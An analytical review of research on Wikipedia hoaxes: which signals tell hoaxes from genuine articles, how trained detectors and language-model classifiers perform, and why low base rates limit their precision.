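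That evidence is weaker than it looks. Even if every view carried the same risk of exposure, some hoaxes would by luck collect many views before anyone spoke up, and those would also tend to last longest. The rank correlation between daily traffic and survival is more informative. It was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that busier hoaxes always survived for less time. Readers therefore seem to provide some protection, but not much, and the fact that an article has had thousands of readers is poor evidence that any of them checked it.

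The researchers also used five months of Wikipedia's server logs to find which web pages had sent visitors to hoaxes. After they removed visits made around the time of creation, patrol, flagging and deletion, 213 hoaxes with 23,353 views remained. Counting all search engines as one link, most of these hoaxes had no more than one incoming link that anybody had followed, but 7% had five or more.

### Four matched groups

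To find out what distinguished hoaxes from other articles, Kumar and colleagues compared four groups:

- Successful hoaxes had passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day.
- Failed hoaxes had been caught during patrol.
- Wrongly flagged articles had carried a hoax warning until editors cleared them.
- Legitimate articles had never carried one.

Only 301 hoaxes qualified as successful. The researchers matched each one with an article from each of the other groups created on the same day, because Wikipedia's customs changed over the roughly seven years the sample covers. The requirement of five views a day excludes many hoaxes that lasted because hardly anyone saw them, so the results are less representative of hoaxes that few people read.

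| Signal | Legitimate | Wrongly flagged | Successful hoaxes | Failed hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of text (median) | 71 | 81 | 134 | 105 |
| Plain text as a share of the source (mean) | 58% | 81% | 71% | 92% |
| Links to other Wikipedia articles (median) | 12 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Such links per 100 words (median) | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Links to other websites per 100 words (mean) | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
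| Name already mentioned in another article | about 60% | about 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Creator's account under an hour old | 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

### Appearance

The source of a Wikipedia article contains both the text people read and the markup that produces links, references, images and information boxes. Kumar and colleagues calculated the plain-text share by removing the markup and dividing the number of remaining words by the original number. The average for legitimate articles was 58%, or 116 of every 200 words. Pages with a high share look bare because they contain little markup.

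Failed hoaxes were 92% plain text. Successful hoaxes averaged 71%, and true articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes averaged 81%, so by this measure alone the successful hoaxes looked more like legitimate articles than the wrongly flagged ones did. The wrongly flagged articles were not unusually short, with a median of 81 words against 71 for legitimate articles, so editors were probably made more suspicious by a lack of formatting than by a lack of text.

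The 92% figure partly reflects what patrollers look for, not just how hoaxers write, because patrollers who distrust bare pages will mostly catch bare hoaxes. It is also hard to tell how much formatting protects a hoax, because someone who takes care over an information box probably takes care over the story too, and a page that survives has more time to collect links and templates from other editors.

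The volunteers who review drafts may have the same preference for tidy pages. Kudpung (2018), a Wikipedia administrator, quotes a colleague who, in a very small sample, found reviewers rejecting potentially viable biographies for "relatively trivial stylistic reasons" or for missing inline citations.

Hoaxes had fewer links to other websites, as expected when there is nothing real to link to. But the median number of links was zero in all four groups, so at least half of the legitimate articles had none either. A lack of links is a reason to look for sources, but it is only weak evidence of a hoax.

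### Link coherence

Link coherence is higher when the subjects that an article links to belong together. If an article links to n others, and L pairs of those others have a link between them in either direction, then:

link coherence = L ÷ [n × (n − 1) ÷ 2]

The article itself does not count as one of the n.

In a hypothetical example, an entry on a medieval bridge links to articles on a town, a river, a county, a cathedral and a bishop. These five articles form ten possible pairs. The town's article is linked with the other four, the bishop's with the cathedral's, and the county's with the river's and the cathedral's. Seven of the ten pairs are connected, so the link coherence is 70%. An entry on an invented bridge might instead link to articles on a river, a Persian poet, a kind of granite, a Danish admiral and a war. If only the articles on the admiral and the war are connected, the score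 is 10%.

Kumar and colleagues found that legitimate articles tended to have higher link coherence than successful hoaxes. They compared articles with similar numbers of links because coherence usually falls as the number of links rises. An article with thirty links is bound to include some that are barely related to each other.

The researchers left out articles with ten links or fewer, where one chance connection can change the score a great deal, and the rare articles with more than forty. This limits the signal's use, because the median successful hoax had 11 links and a large share, perhaps nearly half, had too few to score. Most failed hoaxes also had too few, but patrollers were already catching those.

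Kumar and colleagues conclude on their project page that an article's content is easy to fake but its relation to other articles is not. The averages for link coherence fit this conclusion. Their data on earlier mentions suggest that some hoaxers try to fake that relation too.

### Earlier mentions of the name

People often create an article because other articles already refer to its subject. An invented subject should have no such earlier references. Kumar and colleagues tested this by searching Wikipedia's entire revision history, 11 terabytes of text, for mentions of each article's title in other articles before the article was created.

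The search found an earlier mention for about 60% of non-hoaxes, 40% of successful hoaxes and 20% of failed ones. The order is as expected, but the gap between real and invented subjects is smaller than one might guess, partly because the search matched exact strings of characters regardless of meaning. A search for the newspaper *The Times* would also find the Bob Dylan song "The Times They Are a-Changin'". Some failed hoaxes had everyday titles such as "Texas style", which would turn up in unrelated articles.

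This measure counts mentions of the name, whether or not they were linked. Kumar and colleagues did not test the number of inbound links as a sign of fabrication. They counted links that readers had followed, from the web and from Wikipedia itself, only to measure a hoax's impact. Their results therefore do not show how strongly the "orphan" label, which first drew attention to Jack Robichaux, suggests a hoax.

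The age of the first mention distinguished hoaxes from legitimate articles better than whether a mention existed. Among legitimate articles with a mention, 75% had their first one more than a year before the article, and under 5% had it less than an hour before. For successful hoaxes, the figures were 35% and 24%. These percentages must cover only articles that had a mention, because 35% and 24% add up to more than the 40% of successful hoaxes that had one. Roughly one in ten of all successful hoaxes therefore had a first mention less than an hour old, so this is a good warning sign but would miss most of them.

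Kumar and colleagues suspected that hoaxers were planting these mentions to make their articles look supported. Article creators had added the first mention about as often for hoaxes (21%) as for non-hoaxes (19%), although the researchers had expected many of the hoax mentions to come from the hoaxer's own account. Users who had not logged in had added 45% of the first mentions of successful hoaxes, compared with 19% for legitimate articles.

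The most likely explanation is that many hoaxers logged out first. The researchers reached this conclusion but could not confirm it, and some of the anonymous edits may have come from friends who were in on the joke. They also suspected that hoaxers had made some of the mentions from other registered accounts, but could not verify that either. For a checker, the editor's identity matters less than whether anyone with an established record had mentioned the subject before.

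### Creator history

Three-quarters of the legitimate articles came from people whose accounts were more than a year old. Their median number of earlier edits was at least 500, the point at which the researchers stopped counting. Only 3% of legitimate articles came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 25% of successful hoaxes and 60% of failed ones.

The figure for wrongly flagged articles was also 25%. Knowing that an account is under an hour old therefore helps to separate hoaxes from ordinary new articles, but not successful hoaxes from true articles that have already aroused suspicion. Beginners often don't know how a Wikipedia article should look, and a badly formatted page from a brand-new account looks like a hoax for two reasons. Account age is more useful for choosing which articles to check than for deciding whether a disputed article is a hoax.

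By Bayes' rule, each signal should multiply the odds of a hoax by the signal's frequency among successful hoaxes divided by its frequency among genuine articles.

| Signal | Successful hoaxes | Genuine articles | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account under an hour old | 25% | 3% | × 8 |
| First mention under an hour old, if there is one | 24% | under 5% | × 5 or more |
| First mention by an anonymous user, if there is one | 45% | 19% | × 2.4 |
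| No earlier mention | 60% | about 40% | × 1.5 |
| First mention over a year old, if there is one | 35% | 75% | × 0.5 |

Suppose that one in a hundred articles is a successful hoax. If an article's creator registered within the past hour, the probability that it is such a hoax rises from 1% to about 8%. That justifies a closer look, but a checker who deleted every such article would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The absence of earlier mentions raises the probability from 1% to only about 1.5%.

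Multiplying the factors together would exaggerate the evidence because the signals overlap. For example, someone who registers to write a single hoax is also likely to choose a subject nobody has mentioned. The table has no row for link coherence, length or formatting because averages and medians do not show how many articles fall on either side of a given value.

The strongest signal in the table no longer works in that form, because Wikipedia now stops people from creating articles directly until their accounts are four days old and have made ten edits. The rule began in September 2017 as a six-month experiment, the autoconfirmed article creation trial. New users could still write drafts for review. During the trial, fewer unsuitable pages appeared among the articles, and the number of newcomers who stayed was largely unaffected. Editors then voted 207 to 26 to keep the rule, and Kudpung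 dates its permanent introduction to 26 April 2018.

A hoaxer can now wait four days and make ten harmless edits, or submit a draft, which is how the Amberlihisar article got through. The rule at least gives a checker more edits to examine. In *Characterization and Detection of Malicious Behavior on the Web*, Kumar (2017) found that early edits can help with the related problem of identifying vandals. In his sample, 65% of vandals but only 10% of ordinary users made their first edit to an article rather than to a discussion page or other non-article page. It is uncertain whether hoaxers differ as sharply from ordinary users, because vandals are often crude, while a patient hoaxer has good reason to behave well at first.

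### Attention before a hoax appears

Anis Elebiary and Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia looked at what the public was reading when a hoax appeared, rather than at the article or its creator. In *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, they took 190 hoaxes from Wikipedia's public list. Traffic records covered the creation dates of 83, and the researchers compared each of those 83 with all the legitimate articles created the same day.

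They could not count visits to a page that did not yet exist, so they used the articles it would link to as a stand-in for its topic. They then compared median traffic to those articles in the seven days before creation (B) with the seven days after (A):

relative change = (B − A) ÷ (B + A)

If the linked articles had 120 views before and 80 after, the result is 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2. A positive number means more of the views came before the article appeared. The researchers subtracted the average for the day's legitimate articles so a general rise or fall in Wikipedia's traffic would not affect the comparison.

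The hoax had the higher value in 75 of the 83 cases, far more than the roughly half that chance would normally produce. The mean difference was 0.123. If traffic around a typical legitimate article were the same before and after its creation, that difference would mean a hoax's linked articles had about 28% more traffic in the week before its creation than in the week after. The count of 75 is safer evidence than the mean, because the published confidence interval around the mean is implausibly narrow for such a small and varied sample.

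Elebiary and Ciampaglia interpret this as a sign that attention to a topic encourages people to invent things about it. It is a reasonable interpretation, though the formula measures only whether attention was higher before than after. A topic whose popularity was steadily fading would also score above zero. Earlier work that they cite had found bursts of attention before the creation of new Wikipedia articles in general, so the difference between hoaxes and genuine articles is one of degree. (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke describe the result the wrong way round, as hoaxes attracting more attention after creation.)

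The articles a hoax links to are also only a rough guide to its topic. A link to "United States of America", for example, reveals little about the subject. The traffic counts also include automated visitors. Bayer and Kolbe (2023), in *Hoaxers prefer currently-popular topics*, call the before-and-after comparison somewhat simplistic relative to earlier research on Wikipedia traffic. Because the hoaxes came from the public list, the finding may not apply to hoaxes that patrollers remove in the first hour.

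Popularity could help a patroller decide when to be alert, but it is poor evidence that any one article is a hoax. News also leads people to write many genuine articles, and readers looking up a real event will visit the same linked pages.

### Do the appearance signals hold up elsewhere?

In Kumar and colleagues' data, the median successful hoax was nearly twice as long as the median legitimate article. Two other datasets give different results, so a checker may be wrong to suspect new articles because they are long.

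Elebiary and Ciampaglia found that most hoaxes were about as long as legitimate articles from the same day, or slightly shorter, with a few very long exceptions. When they say hoaxes have "more plain text", they mean that plain text makes up a larger share of the source, not that hoaxes have more words. In Hoaxpedia, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's collection of 311 hoaxes, the median hoax has 1,057 words and the median genuine article has 1,777. They call these medians similar and consistent with the earlier study, but the median genuine article is 68% longer.

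| | Kumar and colleagues | Elebiary and Ciampaglia | Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoaxes | 301 that lasted and had readers | 190 from the public list | 311 from several collections |
| Genuine articles | One from the same day for each hoax | All from the same day | Those with similar titles, of any age |
| Length of hoaxes | Longer: 134 words against 71 | Similar or slightly shorter | Shorter: 1,057 words against 1,777 |
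| Plain-text share of hoaxes | Higher | Higher | – |
| Links to other articles, per 100 words | Fewer | Similar | – |
| Links to other websites, per 100 words | Fewer | Fewer | – |

The choice of genuine articles probably explains much of the reversal. New Wikipedia articles are often only a few sentences long, so a hoaxer who writes two paragraphs has exceeded the median length. An article that Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke chose for its title may have been growing for fifteen years. The median hoax in Hoaxpedia is also about eight times as long as the median in Kumar and colleagues' successful group. Length is therefore not a stable signal of fabrication, and a checker could use word count only if it knew what kind of genuine article to expect.

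A high share of plain text and a shortage of external links look like more dependable signs of a hoax, because hoaxes differed in the same direction in both studies that measured these features. The support is still modest. The samples probably share some well-known hoaxes, and both studies compared hoaxes with new articles, so neither result shows that a hoax will look bare beside a mature article.

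Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke found almost no difference between the writing in hoaxes and in genuine articles. The median sentence had about 22 words in hoaxes and 21 in genuine articles. A standard readability formula estimated that readers would need 9.5 years of schooling for the hoaxes and 9.4 for the genuine articles. One editor in a deletion discussion wrote, "I wouldn't have questioned it had I come across it organically."

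Later edits did differ between hoaxes and genuine articles. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke could retrieve edit histories for 164 of the hoaxes. They divided each article's life into four equal parts and looked for bursts of editing. Both kinds of article tended to have a burst at the start, but editing of the hoaxes then dropped off. The hoaxes' burst scores for the two middle quarters were 0.02 and 0.04, against 0.17 and 0.22 for genuine articles. In the last quarter, the hoaxes' score rose to 0.75, against 0.42 for genuine articles.

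The researchers attribute the final burst to the deletion discussion, so it would not appear in the history of a hoax that nobody has yet questioned. The quiet middle period would already be visible, but a genuine article on an obscure subject may also go years without an edit.

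## A trained detector and human raters on the same articles

None of the signals in the deleted hoaxes was reliable enough to use alone, so Kumar and colleagues trained a detector to combine them. It used ten measurements of each article and did not analyze the wording. Four described appearance: word count, the share of plain text, and the density of links to other articles and to outside websites. The fifth was link coherence. Three more covered prior mentions (their number, the age of the first one, and who had added it), and the last two were the age of the creator's account and its number of earlier edits.

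The detector was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the creator's account is less than a day old and, if so, whether the page has any links. A program builds each tree from a different random sample of labelled examples, choosing the questions that best separate hoaxes from genuine articles. Each tree then classifies a new article, and the share of trees that classify it as a hoax is its score. A forest can combine signals, for example by treating a bare page as harmless if a veteran wrote it but suspicious if a newcomer did. Random forests worked better than the two other standard methods the researchers tried, logistic regression and support vector machines.

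### Four questions for the detector

The researchers trained a separate version of the detector for each of four questions. Every test set had equal numbers of the two kinds of article, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Question | Articles compared | Accuracy | AUC | Most useful signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this article a hoax? | 301 successful hoaxes and as many never-flagged articles from the same days | 92% | 98% | Creator history and link coherence |
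| Is this flagged article really a hoax? | 960 wrongly flagged articles and as many deleted hoaxes | 76% | 86% | Creator history |
| Will this hoax pass patrol? | 2,692 hoaxes that passed and as many that patrollers caught | 66% | 71% | Appearance and creator history |
| Will this hoax outlast a given time? | Hoaxes that did and hoaxes that did not | – | up to about 75% | – |

To find the most useful signals, Kumar and colleagues tested each family of signals alone, then started with the best and added the others one at a time. Every family helped, but each addition helped less than the one before. Prior mentions came last for the first question and second for the question about flagged articles. A family that comes late may still be useful on its own, since its information may overlap with that of the families added before it.

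It was hard to predict whether a hoax would pass patrol. Much probably depended on things the ten measurements didn't cover, such as how believable the story was or which patroller opened the page. To predict survival, the researchers tried cut-offs from one minute to one year. The AUC rose until the cut-off reached about a day, then levelled off.

The fall in AUC from 98% to 86% between the first two questions matters most to a checker. No one had ever suspected the genuine articles in the first test, and most articles of that kind come from experienced editors. In the second test, every genuine article had looked like a hoax to somebody. The second test also included crude hoaxes, but results in disputed cases are still likely to be closer to 86% than to 98%.

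### Steve Moertel and Maurice Foxell

Kumar and colleagues then ran the detector over Wikipedia's entire revision history to look for hoaxes that were still online. They describe finding an article on Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had lasted 6 years and 11 months, and one on Maurice Foxell, an "alleged" children's author and Knight Commander of the Royal Victorian Order, which had lasted 1 year and 7 months. In both cases the researchers flagged the article and a Wikipedia editor deleted it.

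Maurice Frederic Foxell (1888–1981) was a real person, a clergyman at St Paul's Cathedral and later a chaplain to George VI and Elizabeth II. He held the knighthood and wrote the children's book *Ten Little Pigs*. The National Portrait Gallery in London has a 1965 portrait of him, and the Imperial War Museum has some of his private papers. The deleted article may have contained false statements, but both claims that the researchers singled out were true.

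One of the two published successes therefore appears to have been a false alarm, and the editor who was supposed to catch such mistakes agreed with it. Checking a library catalogue would have been better. Two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they do show that an editor's agreement is weak confirmation when the editor starts from an article the detector has already flagged.

### Readers against the detector

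Patrollers may search the web and look up an article's creator, but most readers probably do neither. To find out what such readers can detect, Kumar and colleagues took 64 successful hoaxes and 64 genuine articles from the same days. They paired each hoax with five different genuine articles, making 320 pairs. Ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw each pair side by side and had to pick out the hoax without searching the web.

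Each batch of three pairs included one test pair with an obvious answer, because its genuine article was about a country. Raters knew they would not be paid if they got the test pair wrong, but they did not know which pair it was. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got fewer than 75% of the test pairs right, which left 2,942 of the 3,200 answers.

Raters were right 66% of the time. Ordinary readers would probably do worse, because no one tells them that one of two articles is false. The full detector, retrained to compare two articles, was right on 86% of the same pairs, and a version that used only the appearance signals was right on 47%.

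The last figure follows from how the researchers built the pairs. They chose genuine articles that, as a group, closely matched the hoaxes in length, formatting, and numbers of links, sections, images and references. Suppose half the hoaxes and half the genuine articles are long and the rest are short. In a quarter of random pairs only the hoax is long, in another quarter only the genuine article is long, and in the remaining half both are the same length. Always choosing the shorter article, or always the longer one, is then wrong as often as it is right. The same is true of any rule based on features equally common in both groups. With 320 pairs, 47% is well within the range expected by chance.

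The finding that training on appearance does no better than random applies only to articles matched for appearance, though Kumar and colleagues present it as general on their project page. In the paper's conclusion, they write that superficial features alone can identify hoaxes "quite accurately", which fits the differences they had found between unmatched hoaxes and genuine articles.

The task was also harder for the full detector when the hoaxes were as well presented as the genuine articles. It ordered 86% of these matched pairs correctly, compared with an AUC of 98% in the first test. The two figures are roughly comparable because an AUC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, although the researchers trained the two versions of the detector differently.

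The raters did better than the comparison with the detector suggests. They scored 16 points above chance, and since appearance was no help in these pairs, they must have done it by judging what the articles said, which the detector ignored. The detector's 20-point lead came from records the raters could not see. A rater who could also look up the creator's history might have closed much of the gap.

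The raters probably lost some accuracy by trusting appearance. They tended to suspect the shorter article, although the hoax was, if anything, the longer one. They also suspected articles with fewer links and, to a lesser extent, less formatting. Kumar and colleagues ranked the 64 hoaxes by how often raters identified them. The median length of the third that was hardest to identify was about 2.7 times that of the easiest third, and the harder hoaxes also had more links and markup.

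### What titles gave away

The rater experiment is better evidence than the Jar'Edo Wens case on whether readers notice an odd name, because it collected about 46 usable answers per article from people who did not know which one was false.

| | Hoaxes | Raters who were right | Genuine articles | Raters who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Mama Mo Yeah | 96% | USS Charles P. Crawford (SP-366) | 96% |
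| | Burger King Stunners | 96% | Alpine skiing at the 2002 Winter Olympics – Women's slalom | 96% |
| | Breast Touching Festival of China | 88% | List of Naruto episodes (season 4) | 91% |
| Hardest | TV5 (Malaysia) | 33% | Țițeica | 29% |
| | Tom Prescillo | 34% | DXMM | 31% |
| | Alexander Ivanovich Popov | 36% | Better Made Potato Chips Inc. | 36% |

The title alone was often enough to expose the easiest hoaxes. But raters also doubted genuine articles with strange or comic titles, including one called "Olympiacos B.C. vs Punch Delft (prehistory)". Rejecting every article with such a title would have caught the hoax "Mama Mo Yeah" but also excluded a genuine article about a potato chip maker.

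An ordinary name doesn't show that an article is genuine either. Many of the hardest hoaxes to detect were detailed biographies of invented people with ordinary names, such as Alan MacMasters. Asking more people would not have helped with these hoaxes. Only a third of the answers about TV5 (Malaysia) were right, so a majority vote would have labeled the hoax as genuine and the genuine articles beside it as hoaxes.

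Raters saw both the title and the text, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. DXMM is a real radio station in the Philippines, but its article was very short, had no links and described the station as "the fruit of missions". The text may have hurt the article's credibility more than the opaque name did. Showing raters the same text under two different titles would separate the two effects, and would also show whether a detector should consider how a subject is named. The 2016 version used the title only as a string to search for in other articles.

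### One true alarm in a hundred

All of these scores come from sets in which half the articles were hoaxes. Hoaxes are much rarer in practice. Suppose that 1 article in 1,000 is a hoax and that the detector is right about 92% of hoaxes and 92% of genuine articles. Among 100,000 articles, it would catch 92 of the 100 hoaxes and wrongly flag 7,992 of the 99,900 genuine articles. Only 92 of its 8,084 alarms, or about 1%, would be right.

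In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of genuine articles that set off a false alarm:

precision = (b × r) ÷ [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

The same detector's precision is 92% if half the articles are hoaxes, 56% if one in ten is, and 10% if one in a hundred is.

The AUC of 98% is less impressive than it sounds, for the same reason. It means that, on average, 2% of genuine articles score higher than a given hoax. In this example, a reviewer working down from the highest score would have to read about 2,000 genuine articles before reaching the hoax.

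A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but also misses more hoaxes. The published figures do not say by how much. A rough estimate is possible by assuming that the scores of hoaxes and of genuine articles follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 98% then implies an accuracy of about 93% on a balanced test, close to the 92% that Kumar and colleagues measured, and it gives the following results for the same 100,000 articles:

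| Genuine articles flagged | Hoaxes caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (the original threshold) | 92 | 7,992 | 1% |
| 1% | 72 | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 21 | 10 | 68% |

The lower rows are the least certain because they depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores are likely to depart from the assumption. The test's 301 genuine articles are too few to check these rows, since a single false alarm is already a rate of 0.3%.

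The alternative is to add another check. Suppose a reviewer opens a cited source for every flagged article, and this exposes 90% of the hoaxes but also raises doubts about 5% of the genuine articles. That would leave 83 of the 92 hits and 400 of the 7,992 false alarms, so 17% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A second check of the same quality would raise that to about 79%.

This calculation holds only if the new check makes different mistakes from the detector. The genuine articles the detector flags will tend to be poorly linked pages by beginners on subjects that few others have mentioned, and sources for these subjects may be hard to find. If the source check wrongly flagged half of these articles instead of 5%, 3,996 false alarms would remain and only 2% of alarms would be correct. Checking account age or prior mentions again would add nothing, because the detector already uses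 them.

The base rate causes the opposite problem once an editor has flagged an article. Editors eventually deleted about 96% of flagged articles, so nearly all of them were hoaxes, at least in the editors' judgement. If the detector were right about 76% of hoaxes and 76% of genuine articles, it would correctly label 730 of the 960 wrongly flagged articles as genuine, but it would also label about 5,100 hoaxes as genuine. Only one in eight of its "genuine" labels would be right. Such a label could still justify a second look before deletion, especially as an unjust deletion may drive a new contributor away, but it would be a poor reason to clear an article automatically.

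### Whose judgement the detector learned

*False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey that Kumar co-wrote, describes the 98% as indicating "a near perfect classifier". But the figure measures agreement with Wikipedia's editors, who can see some of the evidence the detector uses. If patrollers are quicker to suspect newcomers, a detector trained on the hoaxes they catch will also flag newcomers' articles more readily.

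Undiscovered hoaxes create a related problem, because the researchers treated an article as genuine if nobody had ever flagged or deleted it. The biography of Jacob Isaacson, online from 2008 to 2026, would have counted as genuine under that rule. The editor who describes its exposure in *seventeen year wikipedia hoax* (2026) did not suspect a hoax at first and nominated the article for deletion because it was poorly sourced.

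A few mislabelled articles would hardly have changed the results. If 1 unflagged article in 1,000 is a hoax, a sample of 301 will usually contain none. Undiscovered hoaxes, which are missing from the hoax half of the test, matter much more. If there were 300 of these by established editors, in addition to the 301 known successful hoaxes, and the detector caught only 20% of them, its true recall would be 56%, but the test would still show 92%.

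This undermines the 98% more for some signals than for others. All 301 hoaxes had passed patrol, so a new account or a bare page had not been enough to get them deleted at the start. People exposed several of the famous hoaxes by following references or knowing the subject, and the ten measurements include neither. Editors also cannot see link coherence at a glance, yet on its own it did as well as creator history, which is hard to explain if the detector was only copying the editors' habits.

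The objection is stronger for the 86% result on flagged articles. Editors usually settled those cases within a day and could see the creator's history, which was the signal that best predicted their verdict. The detector may therefore have succeeded partly by predicting which creators editors distrust. If Foxell's article had been in the data, its deletion would have counted as a correctly identified hoax.

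### Later tests and Wikipedia's own tools

Other researchers cannot fully repeat the 2016 test because the public data do not include the creators' edit histories. The data, from Stanford SNAP, contain the text and markup of 64 hoaxes and 64 genuine articles, apparently those from the rater experiment. The dataset's description lists each article as having at least 100 views a day, which is probably a mistake, since only about a dozen of the hoaxes that lasted a week were that popular. Appearance is easy to measure from the files, but the original researchers matched the hoaxes and genuine articles on appearance.

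Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke later built a classifier that used the timeline of an article's edits, and they tried it with 2, 10 or 100 genuine articles for every hoax, which is more realistic than equal numbers. But an exposed hoax's timeline includes the burst of editing around its deletion, so the classifier may partly have been detecting that editors had already found the hoax.

Wikipedia's own scoring tools were built for purposes other than detecting hoaxes. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, developed a "draft quality" model that sorts new pages into spam, vandalism, attacks and acceptable pages, with no separate category for hoaxes. The model learned from administrators' stated reasons for deleting pages, so it reflects their judgement, as the 2016 detector does. The project's task list on Wikimedia Phabricator includes a manually checked set of bad pages and statistical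 models of their sentence grammar. Such a model should catch crude pages but would probably miss a hoax written in good encyclopedic prose.

The draft quality model was part of a scoring service called ORES. The Foundation began to retire ORES in late 2023 and replaced it with a system called Lift Wing, according to a notice in *Wikipedia article quality classification*, the code for a related model. Some of the old models still run on Lift Wing, but nobody retrains them, and the quality of their predictions may drift, according to the notice. Chatbot prose is one likely cause.

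Newer work has focused on individual edits. In *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, Trokhymovych (2023) reported a model that was more accurate than ORES and less biased against certain groups of contributors. *ORES-Inspect* describes a tool that lets editors relabel edits and check, for example, whether ORES is unfair to newcomers. A hoax detector that relies on account age would need the same audit. Giving account age less weight would be fairer to newcomers but would probably let more hoaxes through.

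## Judging from the text alone

The 2016 detector ignored what an article said, but human raters who saw only the page did better than chance, so the wording must contain some evidence that a program could use. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke ran the first systematic test of this idea on Hoaxpedia, their collection of 311 hoaxes.

### Hoaxes and their nearest neighbours

To find genuine articles on subjects similar to those of the hoaxes, the researchers used a language model to turn each title into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for titles with similar meanings. For each hoax, they took the 2, 10 or 100 genuine articles with the closest titles, which gave them three datasets of increasing difficulty.

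This works well when a title describes its subject. The nearest neighbours of "Balboa Creole French" should be other creole languages, so a classifier would have to use something other than the topic to tell them apart. "Alan MacMasters" describes its subject much less clearly, and its neighbours are more likely to be other men named Alan than other inventors of kitchen appliances. The topic therefore probably still gives a classifier some clues.

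Simple measures of style were nearly useless for telling hoaxes from genuine articles. Median word length was 4.35 letters in hoaxes and 4.36 in genuine articles, and sentence length and readability helped just as little. An editor in one deletion discussion conceded that the story had a "credible feel" and objected only that it lacked sources.

### Nine classifiers

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke trained nine fairly small language models to label articles as hoax or genuine. Each was trained on a little over 200 hoaxes and tested on about 100 others. The scores below are F1 for hoaxes. The last row gives the score for calling every test article a hoax.

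| Model | Full text, 1:2 | 1:10 | 1:100 | First sentence only, 1:2 | 1:10 | 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Longformer-base | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Albert-large | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Albert-base | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
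| BERT-large | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| BERT-base | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| T5-large | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| T5-base | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Flag everything | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

RoBERTa-large lost only five points when the number of genuine articles rose fiftyfold, while Albert-base, the smallest model, fell from 0.67 to 0.11. Size alone does not explain the difference, because T5-large, the biggest of the nine models, also did poorly. The researchers suspect that the dataset was too small to train T5-large properly.

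T5-base's 0.51 at one hoax to two genuine articles is hardly better than the score for flagging every article, shown in the last row. Albert-large's 0.30 at one hoax to 100 genuine articles is lower, but it is about fifteen times the score for flagging everything at that ratio, so that model had learned something.

RoBERTa-large's F1 of 0.79 is a good result at a ratio of one hoax to 100 genuine articles. If its precision and recall were equal, it caught about 84 of the 106 hoaxes in the test and raised only 22 false alarms among 9,534 genuine articles. But on a site where 1 article in 1,000 was a hoax, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

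The useful evidence seems to be near the top of the page. RoBERTa can process only about the first 400 words of an article, less than half the length of the median hoax in this collection. Longformer, which can process about eight times as much, did no better.

### How much the first sentence gives away

The first sentence of a Wikipedia article usually says what the subject is, where it is and when it existed. Given only that sentence, most of the models scored below the "flag everything" baseline at the 1:2 ratio. RoBERTa-large scored about 0.6 at every ratio.

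Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke also gave RoBERTa-large the articles without their first sentences. They report that F1 fell by about 2% and conclude that the signs of a hoax are often not in the opening sentences. Their table supports this only at 1:2, where F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.82. It fell from 0.81 to 0.76 at 1:10 and from 0.79 to 0.58 at 1:100, where the model caught only 51% of the hoaxes.

When hoaxes were rare, the first sentence alone (0.62) was about as useful as all the rest of the text (0.58). Some of this may be chance, since a model trained on 222 hoaxes can vary from run to run. But the result fits with the human raters, who often needed little more than a title.

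It is harder to say which features of that sentence the models used. RoBERTa-large did slightly better on first sentences at 1:100 than at 1:2, and Longformer did much better, which the researchers call surprising. The models may have improved because the 1:100 dataset had nearly fifty times as many genuine examples to learn from. Topic may also have been a better clue at 1:100, because the hundredth-closest title is less like the hoax's title than the second-closest, so the genuine articles' subjects differ more from the hoaxes'.

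The age of the genuine articles is a problem here, as it was for length. A page that dozens of volunteers have revised may read differently from one that a single person wrote, whether or not the subject is real. A patroller compares new pages with other new pages, so the 0.79 would mean more if the genuine articles had also been new.

### Perplexity

A language model can also supply evidence without any training on hoaxes. Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by a text. The model reads the text one word (or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each word that actually comes next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

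perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n]

If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as if each word were picked at random from 20 options. One odd name can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. Four words with a probability of 1 in 2 each give a perplexity of 2, but if one of them drops to 1 in 1,000, the perplexity rises to about 9.5.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke measured perplexity with four openly available models: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Average perplexity was higher for hoaxes than for genuine articles, both for full texts and for first sentences. They had expected this because they reasoned that invented content should be harder for a model to predict.

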